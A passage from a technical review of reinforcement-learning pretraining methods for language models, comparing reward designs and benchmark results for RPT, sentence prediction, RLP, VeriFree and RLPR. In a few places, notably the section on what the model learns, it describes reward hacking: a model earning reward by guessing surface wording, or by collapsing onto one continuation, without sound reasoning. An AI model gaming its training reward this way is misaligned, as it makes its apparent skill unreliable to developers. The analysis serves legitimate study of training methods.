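Dong and colleagues tested next-token accuracy on 200 OmniMATH samples held out of training. They sorted the token positions into easy, medium and hard splits with minimum entropies of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so even the easy split leaves out the most predictable tokens.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, plain prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
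| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| RPT model, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

On the easy split, accuracy with reasoning rose from 3.31% to 45.11%, but the starting model already predicted 41.60% of these tokens without reasoning, by naming the most probable one. Most of the rise therefore only recovered accuracy that the starting model lost by reasoning. The gain from RPT is its improvement over plain prediction, which is 3.5 points on the easy split, 4.1 on the medium and 3.3 on the hard.

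Some of those points may reflect familiarity with the source. The RPT model had been trained on OmniMATH solutions, which have a recognisable style, and the starting model had not. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of the starting model given ordinary next-token training on the same solutions. Dong and colleagues trained such a copy for another experiment but do not report its next-token accuracy.

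Accuracy also kept rising with more compute, following the curve $P(C) = A/C^{\alpha} + P^*$, where $C$ is the compute and $P^*$ is the accuracy that training would eventually approach. The fit is close, but the curve has three free parameters and only six measurements per split, all from runs of at most 1,200 steps.

### Transfer to other tasks

The RPT model also did better on questions unlike its training task. When both models reasoned before answering, it scored 71.1 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 68.9 for the other model, and 39.0 on SuperGPQA, compared with 36.1. On MMLU-Pro it scored higher in 12 of 14 subjects, with the largest gains in business (6.5 points) and mathematics (5.5), but 3 points lower in economics.

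Dong and colleagues also report that their model beats a 32-billion-parameter model by 7 points on SuperGPQA and about 22 on MMLU-Pro, but the leads calculated from their own scores are 1.8 and 14.6 points. The reported figures match their model's lead over the 14-billion-parameter model when that model answers without reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model also answered without reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about RPT.

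For the last experiment, they trained three models on 256 ordinary questions with verifiable answers and tested them on 200 others.

| Model | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Starting model with next-token training on OmniMATH | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| RPT model | 56.3 | 58.3 |

Next-token training on the same text reduced the score from 51.2 to 10.7, more than 45 points below RPT. Most of that gap comes from this drop rather than from RPT's improvement over the starting model. The starting model had learned to write long reasoning before it answered. OmniMATH's solutions are short and polished, without false starts or checking, so imitating them teaches the model to skip the reasoning its score depends on. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) left this baseline out of a later comparison, *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, for that reason.

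The lead over the untouched starting model is the more informative figure. It was 5.1 points before RLVR and 5.6 after.

### Predicting whole sentences

The choice of a single token is often a matter of wording. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used whole sentences as targets instead. A program splits each document into sentences and drops the very short ones. The model then trains on two tasks. In the forward task, it predicts a sentence from everything before it. In the two-sided task, it also sees the sentence after the one it must predict. Using a language model to divide texts into reasoning steps did not clearly improve on splitting them into sentences.

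Suppose the target is the sentence about the Irish potato crop. In the forward task, the model has read that Parliament repealed the Corn Laws and that Peel needed opposition votes. It could sensibly go on to the Whigs who supplied those votes, the objections of the Conservatives, or the famine, and only the famine would earn a reward. In the two-sided task, it also sees that "Historians disagree about how much the famine mattered", so it can infer that the missing sentence introduced the famine. It might then write:

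> The Irish famine had sped up the repeal, since the duties kept out cheap grain when food was scarce.

Almost no words in this prediction are in the same place as in the original, so a string match would reject it. Li and colleagues instead use a judge model, which gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation.

Li and colleagues' judge at first compared the prediction with exactly one sentence. This was too strict because one sentence in a worked solution may hold a single formula and another the answer to a whole subproblem. The model often predicted more than one sentence's worth of text, and the judge rejected those predictions. Li and colleagues then showed the judge the next several sentences and had it accept any prediction that matched the beginning of that passage. Training became more stable, the model's responses grew longer, and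 its mathematics scores improved.

The new rule still leaves the judge with difficult decisions. For example, "The famine in Ireland influenced the decision" agrees with the passage but omits the duties. To decide whether it means the same as the beginning of the original, the judge has to know where that beginning ends, and a paraphrase doesn't show this. The judge can also make mistakes, as with any free answer.

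### Gains before and after ordinary RLVR

Li and colleagues collected text from Wikipedia, arXiv papers and online conversations, and removed material that overlapped with their benchmarks. They also added an unreported amount of curated mathematics questions and answers from another Tencent model's late-stage pretraining data. A sentence from one of these curated answers is a much tidier target than a sentence from a web page, so the results do not show how well training on web text alone would work.

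The base models could not attempt the task until they had supervised training on following instructions. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B after that step and after training on sentences.

| Benchmark | Supervised start | After sentence prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.8 | 80.8 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 64.8 | 5.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.3 | 39.4 | 8.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 32.3 | 34.3 | 2.0 |
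| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 50.7 | 56.7 | 6.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 51.7 | 52.7 | 1.0 |

The average gain is 4.2 points, but only 2.0 for the larger Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.2-3B gained 3.1, but nearly two thirds of that came from GPQA Diamond, where its score rose from 16.7 to 28.3. The starting score is below the 25 expected from guessing among four options, so the model may mostly have learned to give a usable answer.

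In mathematics, Li and colleagues also ran ordinary RLVR, with and without sentence prediction beforehand. The scores are again for Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Supervised start | Sentence prediction | RLVR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 90.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.9 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 79.7 |
| Minerva | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 | 42.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
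| Average | 46.0 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 54.3 |

Sentence prediction alone raised the average by 5.8 points, but sentence prediction followed by RLVR scored only 1.8 points higher than RLVR alone. RLVR alone did slightly better than sentence prediction alone. Apparently, the model could also learn much of what it gained from sentence prediction, such as reasoning for longer before it answers, by training on ordinary mathematics questions. The model with both stages also had more training in total, which may account for part of the 1.8 points.

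The baseline in Li and colleagues' experiments is the supervised starting model, which had not trained on the documents their method used. They did not compare their method with continued pretraining on the same documents. The gains could therefore come from the reasoning, the content of the documents or the curated questions, and the experiments cannot separate these.

### Several valid continuations

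A text could usually have continued in several ways, unlike a question such as "What is 17 × 24?", which has one answer. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026), a paper on another form of reinforcement learning, calls the reward for next-token prediction a "pseudo-reward" because raw text has no objective means of verification. The reward does verify that the model wrote what the author wrote. But a model cannot work out which of several equally good words an author chose, and correctly predicting a false or biased sentence earns the same reward as correctly predicting any other.

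Suppose that in texts like the Corn Laws passage, authors continue after "needed" with "opposition" 40% of the time, "the" (as in "the support of the Whigs") 35% of the time, and "Whig" 25% of the time. All three lead to true sentences. If the text contains continuation $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the model predicts it with probability $q_i$, the average reward under exact matching is

$$R = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

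A model that reproduced the authors' habits exactly would earn

$$0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$$

A model that always predicted "opposition" would get an average reward of 0.40, the most any strategy can get. Even perfect reasoning about Peel's position therefore goes unrewarded in 60% of such texts, and training favours a model that never predicts the other two continuations. Ordinary pretraining instead maximises $\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which is highest when $q_i = p_i$, so the model learns to give each continuation a probability equal to its real frequency.

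In a single group of rollouts, the effect looks like noise. Three of eight rollouts might predict "opposition", three "the" and two "Whig", all after the same sound reasoning. If the text has "opposition", those three rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. GRPO then lowers the probability of the sound reasoning in those five rollouts because their predicted word didn't match the text.

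The cap also makes low accuracy hard to interpret. The RPT model predicted only 23.75% of the hard tokens correctly. Some of its other predictions would also have made good text, but nobody has measured how many.

### Longer segments and paraphrases

Longer targets make exact matching even harder. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each word right, it will reproduce a twelve-word sentence only about 7% of the time. Longer targets help only if the checker accepts different wording with the same meaning.

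A judge model could count "needed opposition votes", "needed the support of the Whigs" and "needed Whig votes" as the same prediction, which would raise the cap from 0.40 to 1. But in the forward task with the potato-crop sentence, the possible continuations differ in subject. If authors go on to the famine 40% of the time, to the Whigs 35% and to the Conservatives' objections 25%, the cap stays at 0.40 even if the judge recognises every paraphrase.

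Showing the model the following sentence helps with this, since it makes the famine far more likely than the other two subjects. But it also makes the task less like writing, where a model never sees what comes next, and more like a reading-comprehension exercise. The passage's closing advice would still be hard to predict, because a historian could equally have ended with how long the Conservatives then stayed out of power.

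The judge also has to read every rollout. When Tang and colleagues reproduced the method, they used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which is roughly four times the size of the model they were training.

### Rewarding similar predictions

A cheaper way to give credit for near misses is to compare the vectors with which a language model represents each token. Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, did this at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. Their model writes the next few tokens without any reasoning beforehand, and the reward is

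$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos(h_j, h_j^*)$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens, $h_j$ is the vector from the model's last layer for the $j$th predicted token, and $h_j^*$ is the vector for the $j$th real token. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. "Whig" might then get almost as high a reward as "opposition", without using a judge model.

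Similarity raises the cap but still leaves one best answer. Take three continuations A, B and C, with the same probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and suppose that A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C 0.6, and A and C 0.3. The average reward for always giving one of them is:

- **A:** $0.40 + 0.35 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.755$
- **B:** $0.40 \times 0.8 + 0.35 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.820$
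- **C:** $0.40 \times 0.3 + 0.35 \times 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.580$

The model now does best by always giving B, the continuation most like the others, even though it is not the most common. In general, if a reward scores each prediction separately against the text, a model can maximise it by repeating the prediction with the highest average score. *RLP* (2025) avoids comparing predictions with the text and instead rewards the reasoning according to how much more probable it makes the real token.

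Hwang and colleagues tested their reward on two small models with "fast weights", an architecture that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The table shows average scores on 12 tasks from LongBench, a benchmark for working with long texts.

| Training | LaCT, 760 million parameters | DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 13.5 | 15.7 |
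| Reward for exact matches | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Reward for similarity | 16.9 | 17.0 |

The two reward runs also included ordinary next-token training, which may have kept the models from settling on a single continuation. Most of the gain over ordinary training came with exact matching, which here gave credit for each matching token. Similarity added 0.3 points for one model and 0.5 for the other.

The similarity reward also stopped working well on longer predictions. Scores rose until the model predicted five tokens at a time and were lower at seven, perhaps because the rewards became too alike to distinguish good predictions from bad. The formula compares tokens position by position, so a paraphrase in a different order may score badly. It may also give a wrong word a high score. For example, "hastened" and "delayed" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors could be close even though the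 words have opposite meanings.

### Trying the method on Wikipedia

RPT uses solutions to competition mathematics problems, which are unusually orderly text. In *PretrainZero*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied next-token reasoning to Wikipedia, starting from Qwen3-4B's base model with no supervised warm-up. Training was stable when they chose the tokens to predict at random, but it collapsed when they chose from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, as a filter like RPT's would. The groups of rollouts became all right or all wrong. They attribute this to the noise in real text, where a token may be hard to predict because it is arbitrary or even an error. In competition solutions, high-entropy tokens are more often steps that a model can work out.

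Their remedy is to let the model choose what to hide. It reads a passage, picks a short span, and tries several times to restore it from the text on both sides. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 for an exact match. The choice of span gets a reward equal to the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. With eight attempts, the reward for choosing a span is 0.875 if the model restores it once, 0.5 if it restores it four times, and zero if it always or never restores it. The model therefore learns to pick spans that are hard but possible to restore. However, the highest reward goes to a span that it restores only once, and that success may have been luck.

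The instructions ask the model to hide one or more named things from the passage, with an answer that is short and as unique as possible. In the Corn Laws passage, the model would probably hide "Sir Robert Peel", "potato" or "Anti-Corn Law League". This largely removes the problem of several valid continuations, because few other words would fit. But it also produces the kind of question that a short-answer pipeline would write, which leaves out the explanation of the crop failure and the historians' disagreement.

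After 2,000 steps, Qwen3-4B's scores had risen by 8.43 points on MMLU-Pro, 5.96 on SuperGPQA and 10.60 on average in mathematics. After a further stage of RLVR on general questions, its advantages over a model trained only in that later stage were 2.35, 3.04 and 2.81 points. Training on ordinary questions closed much of the gap, as it did with Li and colleagues' sentence prediction.

Other successors mainly change how much the model reasons. In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian and colleagues (2025) limit the length of the reasoning and move from easy tokens to hard ones. They report improvements of up to 65% in language modelling with 21% of the reasoning length. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to looped language models, which refine a prediction by passing the text through the same layers several times, without writing out any reasoning.

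### A controlled comparison

Tang and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China and Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested token and sentence prediction against a better baseline. They collected 421,000 short solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum, the same kind of text that RPT used. They also used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate 152,000 long solutions with full reasoning and correct final answers. Their experiments used the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

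The two reinforcement learning methods started from a copy of the model trained on the long solutions, then trained it to predict parts of the short ones. The new baseline was a single stage of supervised training on a mix of long and short solutions, so that the model could learn from the short ones and keep its tendency to reason. Another copy trained on the short solutions first and then the long ones. All of them finished with the same RLVR stage. The mathematics columns show averages over six competition benchmarks.

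| Training before RLVR | Mathematics before RLVR | Mathematics after | GPQA Diamond after | MMLU-Pro after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long solutions only | 48.9 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 74.0 |
| Long solutions, then token prediction | 50.8 | 64.2 | 57.7 | 74.0 |
| Long solutions, then sentence prediction | 51.2 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 74.9 |
| Short solutions, then long ones | 48.5 | 51.7 | 54.6 | 71.1 |
| Long and short solutions mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 | 61.0 | 75.8 |

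In mathematics, the models trained with token or sentence prediction finished about 5 points above the model that had seen only long solutions, and here the advantage grew during RLVR instead of shrinking. Outside mathematics, the two methods made little difference. Mixed training scored a further 3 to 4 points higher in mathematics and used less than a sixtieth of the computing time.

Before RLVR, the mixed model looked by far the worst because it sometimes skipped its reasoning or put its answer in the wrong format. RLVR soon corrected this. Comparing the models before RLVR would have led to the opposite conclusion, which is a reason for caution about results that stop there.

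Mixed training also covered more of the short solutions, because it uses much less compute per token. To test whether this wider coverage explained its lead, Tang and colleagues added token or sentence prediction after mixed training and before RLVR. The mathematics average fell slightly, from 67.4 to 66.3 with token prediction and 66.2 with sentence prediction.

### What the model learns to do

Tang and colleagues also looked at 2,048 high-entropy tokens during training. Prediction accuracy with reasoning rose from 29% to 55%, while accuracy without reasoning stayed around 48%. They conclude that nearly half of these tokens needed no reasoning and that the filter does not find the hard ones. The 48% may slightly overstate the share that needed no reasoning, because a model can guess correctly even when the next token is uncertain. If three continuations have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and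 0.25, a model that always picks the first will be right 40% of the time. Reasoning added about 7 points over plain prediction, roughly twice the 3 to 4 points that Dong and colleagues measured for RPT.

The reasoning became shorter and more uniform as training went on. In one example, a solution breaks off after the number of its fourth step. The model guesses at the wording of the missing line and predicts its first word, "Compute", which takes hardly any mathematics. An exact rule rewards a correct token reached this way as much as one reached by derivation. Dong and colleagues had argued that such a rule leaves little room for reward hacking, but it only ensures that a wrong token earns no reward.

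Dong and colleagues had described RPT's reasoning more favourably. They counted keywords and found that the RPT model proposed hypotheses 162% more often than the starting model did when solving problems. But the keywords for a hypothesis were "probably" and "something like", which anyone guessing how a sentence continues would naturally use.

To test whether the shrinking variety had held the model back, Tang and colleagues repeated the token training with two changes that kept the reasoning long and varied. After RLVR, the model's mathematics average was 62.9 with the changes and 64.2 without them.

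Their comparison used only one ratio of long to short solutions, and all the training text was mathematical. Mathematics also suits the mixed baseline, because a program can check final answers and discard the long solutions that are wrong. For a passage on the Corn Laws, a developer would first have to find long reasoning worth imitating, and no simple check could confirm that the reasoning was sound.

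## Rewarding reasoning that makes the real text more probable

When a model is rewarded only for matching the text, helpful reasoning often goes unrewarded. If reasoning raises the probability of the real next word from 2% to 30%, it has clearly helped, but most of the model's predictions will still be wrong. Developers can instead use the probability itself as the reward. In October 2025, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues at NVIDIA applied this idea to ordinary text in *RLP* ("reinforcement learning pre-training").

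The model first writes a "thought", or reasoning about what comes next. The trainer then puts the real next token after the thought and measures the probability the model gives it. The model never has to state a prediction, so there is no answer to check.

### The information-gain reward

The reward for a thought $c$ is

$$r(c) = \ln P_{\text{model}}(w \mid s, c) - \ln P_{\text{copy}}(w \mid s)$$

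Here $w$ is the real next token and $s$ is the text before it. The first term comes from the current model, which predicts $w$ with the thought in its context. The second comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts $w$ without a thought.

Suppose the Corn Laws passage breaks off after "Sir Robert Peel, needed", and the copy gives "opposition" a probability of 0.2. The thought that most of Peel's own party had voted against him might raise this to 0.5. The reward is then $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.2 = \ln 2.5$, or about 0.92 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If a misleading thought lowered the probability to 0.1, the reward would be −0.69. Raising a probability from 0.90 to 0.99 gives a reward of only 0.10, so easy tokens have little effect and RLP doesn't need RPT's entropy filter.

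The logarithm also helps when a text could continue in several ways. In the earlier example, authors continued with "opposition" 40% of the time, "the" 35% and "Whig" 25%. The table compares a thought that leads the model to predict these frequencies with one that makes it far too confident in "opposition".

| Real next word | Without a thought | Balanced thought | Reward | Overconfident thought | Reward |
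|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposition (40%) | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 | 0.90 | +1.50 |
| the (35%) | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.56 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| Whig (25%) | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.92 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Average | | | +0.70 | | −0.06 |

The balanced thought earns a positive reward whichever word the author chose. Under exact matching, the overconfident thought would average a higher reward, 0.39 against 0.345 for the balanced one.

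Before RLP, *Quiet-STaR* (2024) also trained a model to think while reading web text. According to *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), that model writes a short, fixed-length thought after every token and uses it to predict the tokens that follow. *Fast Quiet-STaR* then trains the model in stages until it can predict without writing out any thoughts. RLP instead allows longer thoughts, of up to 2,048 tokens.

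### What the updates change

The model writes 16 thoughts at each chosen position. As in GRPO, the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward. It treats the reward as a fixed number and updates the model only through the tokens of the thoughts. If it also trained the model directly on the real token, the method would partly be ordinary pretraining, and the model could improve by learning the text rather than by thinking. Training on the thoughts still affects how the model predicts the real token, because the same network does both.

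After each update, the copy keeps 99.9% of its old parameters and takes 0.1% from the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the model to be a useful comparison. A copy with no lag would push the rewards towards zero and could lead to degenerate strategies.

Their formulas imply, however, that the copy has no effect on the updates. All 16 thoughts at a position are scored against the same copy on the same token, so the copy's term is identical in every reward and cancels when the trainer subtracts the average. If two thoughts give "opposition" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, their rewards differ by $\ln 5$ whether the copy gives it 0.2 or 0.02. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested four update speeds for the copy and got average scores between 38.8 and 39.5. If their code follows the published algorithm, those differences are only variation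 between runs.

The copy shows whether thinking helps at all, but training still reinforces the best thought in a group even if every thought makes the prediction worse. In one of the paper's examples, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, and the last two become more likely. The paper defends this by arguing that it moves probability away from the more harmful thoughts, so the average reward still rises.

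### What the cross-entropy result proves

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a text, as the average of $-\log q(x)$ over the real tokens $x$, where $q$ is the model's probability. *RLP* includes a proof that, for any given thought,

$$\mathbb{E}[r(c)] = \text{CE}(\text{copy without the thought}) - \text{CE}(\text{model with the thought})$$

The reward is averaged over the tokens that could really come next. Because each of its terms is a log-probability, a thought has a positive average reward only if the model predicts the text better with the thought than the copy does without it. The reward falls if the model becomes more confident in a continuation that authors never write.

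The proof doesn't show that the thought is sound or that the text is true. If a web page gives a wrong date, a thought that recalls the right one loses reward. The thought "historians like to close with a lesson for leaders" would help a model predict the end of the example passage, but it has no bearing on whether the lesson is right. A reward may also be positive because the model has improved since the copy was made, rather than because the thought helped. Only experiments can show whether better prediction leads to better scores on other tasks.

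### Results before and after post-training

Hatamizadeh and colleagues used RLP to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens from academic papers, mathematics textbooks and question-and-answer pairs extracted from web pages. For comparison, they continued pretraining another copy on the same tokens. They also applied RLP to an unfinished version of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, using 250 million tokens, and compared it with the finished base model. They then gave all the models the same post-training, which consisted of supervised training on worked reasoning followed by RLVR on mathematics.

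| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, continued pretraining | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |
| Nemotron 12B, original | 42.81 | 65.31 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.32 | 68.09 |

RLP scored 5.2 points higher than continued pretraining before post-training and 2.6 points higher after it. Much of the 5.2-point lead arose because continued pretraining lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 50.1 to 42.0. RLP instead raised it to 56.1. In mathematics, RLP was only about one point ahead.

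The overall average counts the science benchmarks twice, once with the model's most probable answer and once with sampled answers, which gives science extra weight. The mathematics average for the 1.7B model divides the sum of five scores by six. This makes all six of that model's totals about two points too low but hardly changes the gaps between them.

For the 12B model, the gain of 18.5 points shrinks to 2.8 after post-training. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 24.2 to 53.1 with RLP, but post-training alone raised it to 61.8. The model can hardly have picked up so much knowledge from 250 million tokens after training on nearly 20 trillion. RLP probably taught it to reason before answering, which post-training also teaches. On science after post-training, the RLP model leads by 64.52 to 58.91 when the models give their most probable answers, but the original leads by 66.86 to 64.83 when answers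 are sampled.

### Equal compute and the choice of text

RLP describes its reward as dense because it can score every token in a document. But writing 16 long thoughts for every token would take an enormous amount of compute, so the experiments scored one randomly chosen token per document. A run of 200 updates with 512 documents each used 170 million tokens but rewarded the prediction of only about 102,000.

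RLP needs far more compute per document than continued pretraining. To allow for this, Hatamizadeh and colleagues used 35 times as much text for continued pretraining, drawn from the same collection of questions and worked answers, Nemotron-CrossThink.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.19 |
| Continued pretraining | 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
| Continued pretraining, equal compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
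| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

Their estimate counts generating a token as the same amount of compute as training on one, although generation takes only about a third of the arithmetic, so the comparison favors continued pretraining. But the comparison was made before post-training, which roughly halved RLP's lead in the main experiment. Scores before RLVR can even rank methods in the wrong order, as Tang and colleagues found with token and sentence prediction.

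The choice of text made little difference. RLP on competition mathematics, academic papers, textbooks and web questions produced averages between 41.4 and 42.1, and only CrossThink did clearly better. Such similar results from different sources suggest that the model was not mainly learning from the content. The length of the thoughts mattered much more. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5, far below that of the untrained model, and with a limit of 2,048 it reached 42.2.

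### Comparison with Reinforcement Pre-Training

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each method, first on the same amount of text from OmniMATH and then on CrossThink with the same number of rewarded tokens.

| Comparison | Method | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of text | RPT | 47.50 | 35.88 |
| | RLP | 49.62 | 37.07 |
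| Same number of rewarded tokens | RPT | 36.66 | 34.38 |
| | RLP | 45.95 | 38.76 |

In the first comparison, RPT rewarded many more tokens than RLP but finished 1.7 points behind on average. In the second, RLP led by about 7 points because RPT barely improved on the untrained model, which scored 36.0 in mathematics and 34.5 in science. A small base model probably predicts the exact token so rarely that few groups contain both right and wrong predictions. Even when no thought in a group leads to the right token, RLP can rank the thoughts by the probability each gives that token. Dong and colleagues developed RPT on a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, so the result may reflect the use of a small base model more than a general difference between the two rewards.

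### Using the probability of a reference answer

The same idea works for written questions. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced VeriFree. The model writes its reasoning, the trainer inserts the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

For short answers, this is closely related to ordinary RLVR. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ a sampled answer and $y^*$ the reference answer. An exact-match checker gives 1 if $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. For given reasoning, the average reward over all the answers the model might sample is

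$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference answer, so the sum equals the probability the model gives that answer. If a model would answer "31 years" 70% of the time after some piece of reasoning, the checker's rewards average 0.7 over many samples. VeriFree computes the 0.7 directly, so the reward doesn't depend on which answer is sampled. It can also distinguish reasoning that gives the reference answer a 2% chance from reasoning that gives it 5%, even when eight sampled answers would probably all be wrong.

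The proof assumes that only one string of text is correct. Suppose the reference is "31 years" and the model's reasoning leads to these answers:

| Answer | After reasoning A | After reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
| 31 years | 45% | 60% |
| Thirty-one years | 45% | 0% |
| 30 years | 10% | 40% |
| Reward from a checker that accepts both wordings | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reward from VeriFree | 0.45 | 0.60 |

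Reasoning A is right more often, but VeriFree gives B a higher reward because B uses the reference's wording. This problem gets worse as answers get longer, because there are more ways to word them.

Zhou and colleagues took the collection of questions that Ma and colleagues had made for General-Reasoner and kept only those whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, about 61,000 in total. They compared VeriFree with General-Reasoner's trained checker on the same questions.

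| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Trained checker | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as the checker and slightly better with the larger models. It also needs no second model, since scoring an answer takes only one extra pass through the model being trained. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, so favoring particular wordings too strongly would not lower a model's score.

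### Rewarding the source's wording

The main objection to these methods is that the probability of the real text depends on its wording as well as its content. Reasoning can earn a higher reward by making the author's preferred phrases more probable, even if it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

One reply is that the training compares rollouts on the same question. An awkwardly worded reference answer lowers the reward for all of them, so it doesn't necessarily change which reasoning scores highest. This reply fails when the reasoning affects the choice of words, as in the "31 years" example.

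Zhou and colleagues also tested how much relying on a single reference answer lowers scores. They collected several equivalent answers to each problem in a mathematics data set and trained Qwen3-1.7B with and without them. The extra answers improved the scores only slightly. This may not hold for free-form text, because a mathematical answer usually has a few standard forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6, while an explanation of why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws can be worded in far more ways.

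Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, changed the reward to make it less sensitive to wording. VeriFree in effect multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so one unexpected synonym can ruin the score. Yu and colleagues take their average instead. In their example, two sets of token probabilities differ only in the first value:

| Token probabilities | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
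| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.54 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.55 |

The product of the token probabilities differs by a factor of five, while their average barely changes. However, averaging penalizes a wrong word as lightly as a synonym. In a 20-token answer, the decisive word can change the score by at most 0.05, even if it is the difference between "hastened" and "delayed".

Yu and colleagues then subtract the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, and replace negative results with zero. If reasoning raises the score from 0.60 to 0.75, the reward is 0.15, and if it lowers the score to 0.50, the reward is 0. This removes credit for answers that were easy to guess from the question, but it can't remove the effect of wording that the reasoning itself introduces.

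They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 of General-Reasoner's questions from outside mathematics. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the results were as follows.

| Training | Reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | Probability of the whole answer | 49.4 |
| General-Reasoner | Trained checker | 52.0 |
| Ordinary RLVR | Rules | 52.6 |
| RLPR | Average token probability | 53.6 |

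The lead over simple rules is one point for this model but 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. VeriFree does much worse here than in its own paper. Yu and colleagues trained the VeriFree model themselves because Zhou and colleagues had released results only for Qwen3 models. Each team also found its own method better than the trained checker, so a third-party comparison is useful.

### Probability rewards on long answers

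*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared several of these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. On MATH, which has short answers, all the probability rewards did about as well as a right-or-wrong reward, or slightly better. Qwen scored between 55.9% and 57.4% with every method when it gave its most probable answer.

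The choice of reward mattered more when the model sampled its answers. Qwen then scored 55.4% with the right-or-wrong reward and 44.2% with the log-probability reward. A log-probability reward heavily penalizes a model for giving the reference answer almost no probability, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

They then trained the models on mathematical proofs and on general instructions with long answers. No checker could grade these answers, so they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average $-\log$ probability per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The table shows Qwen's results on the proofs.

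| Training | Perplexity | Reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average token probability, as in RLPR | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 |
| Supervised training without reasoning | 2.77 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from the VeriFree reward because the probability of a long answer is practically zero. At a perplexity of 3.27, a 100-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-51}$. Its log-probability is about −118, which still provides a signal. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also recommends log-probabilities for long references for this reason.

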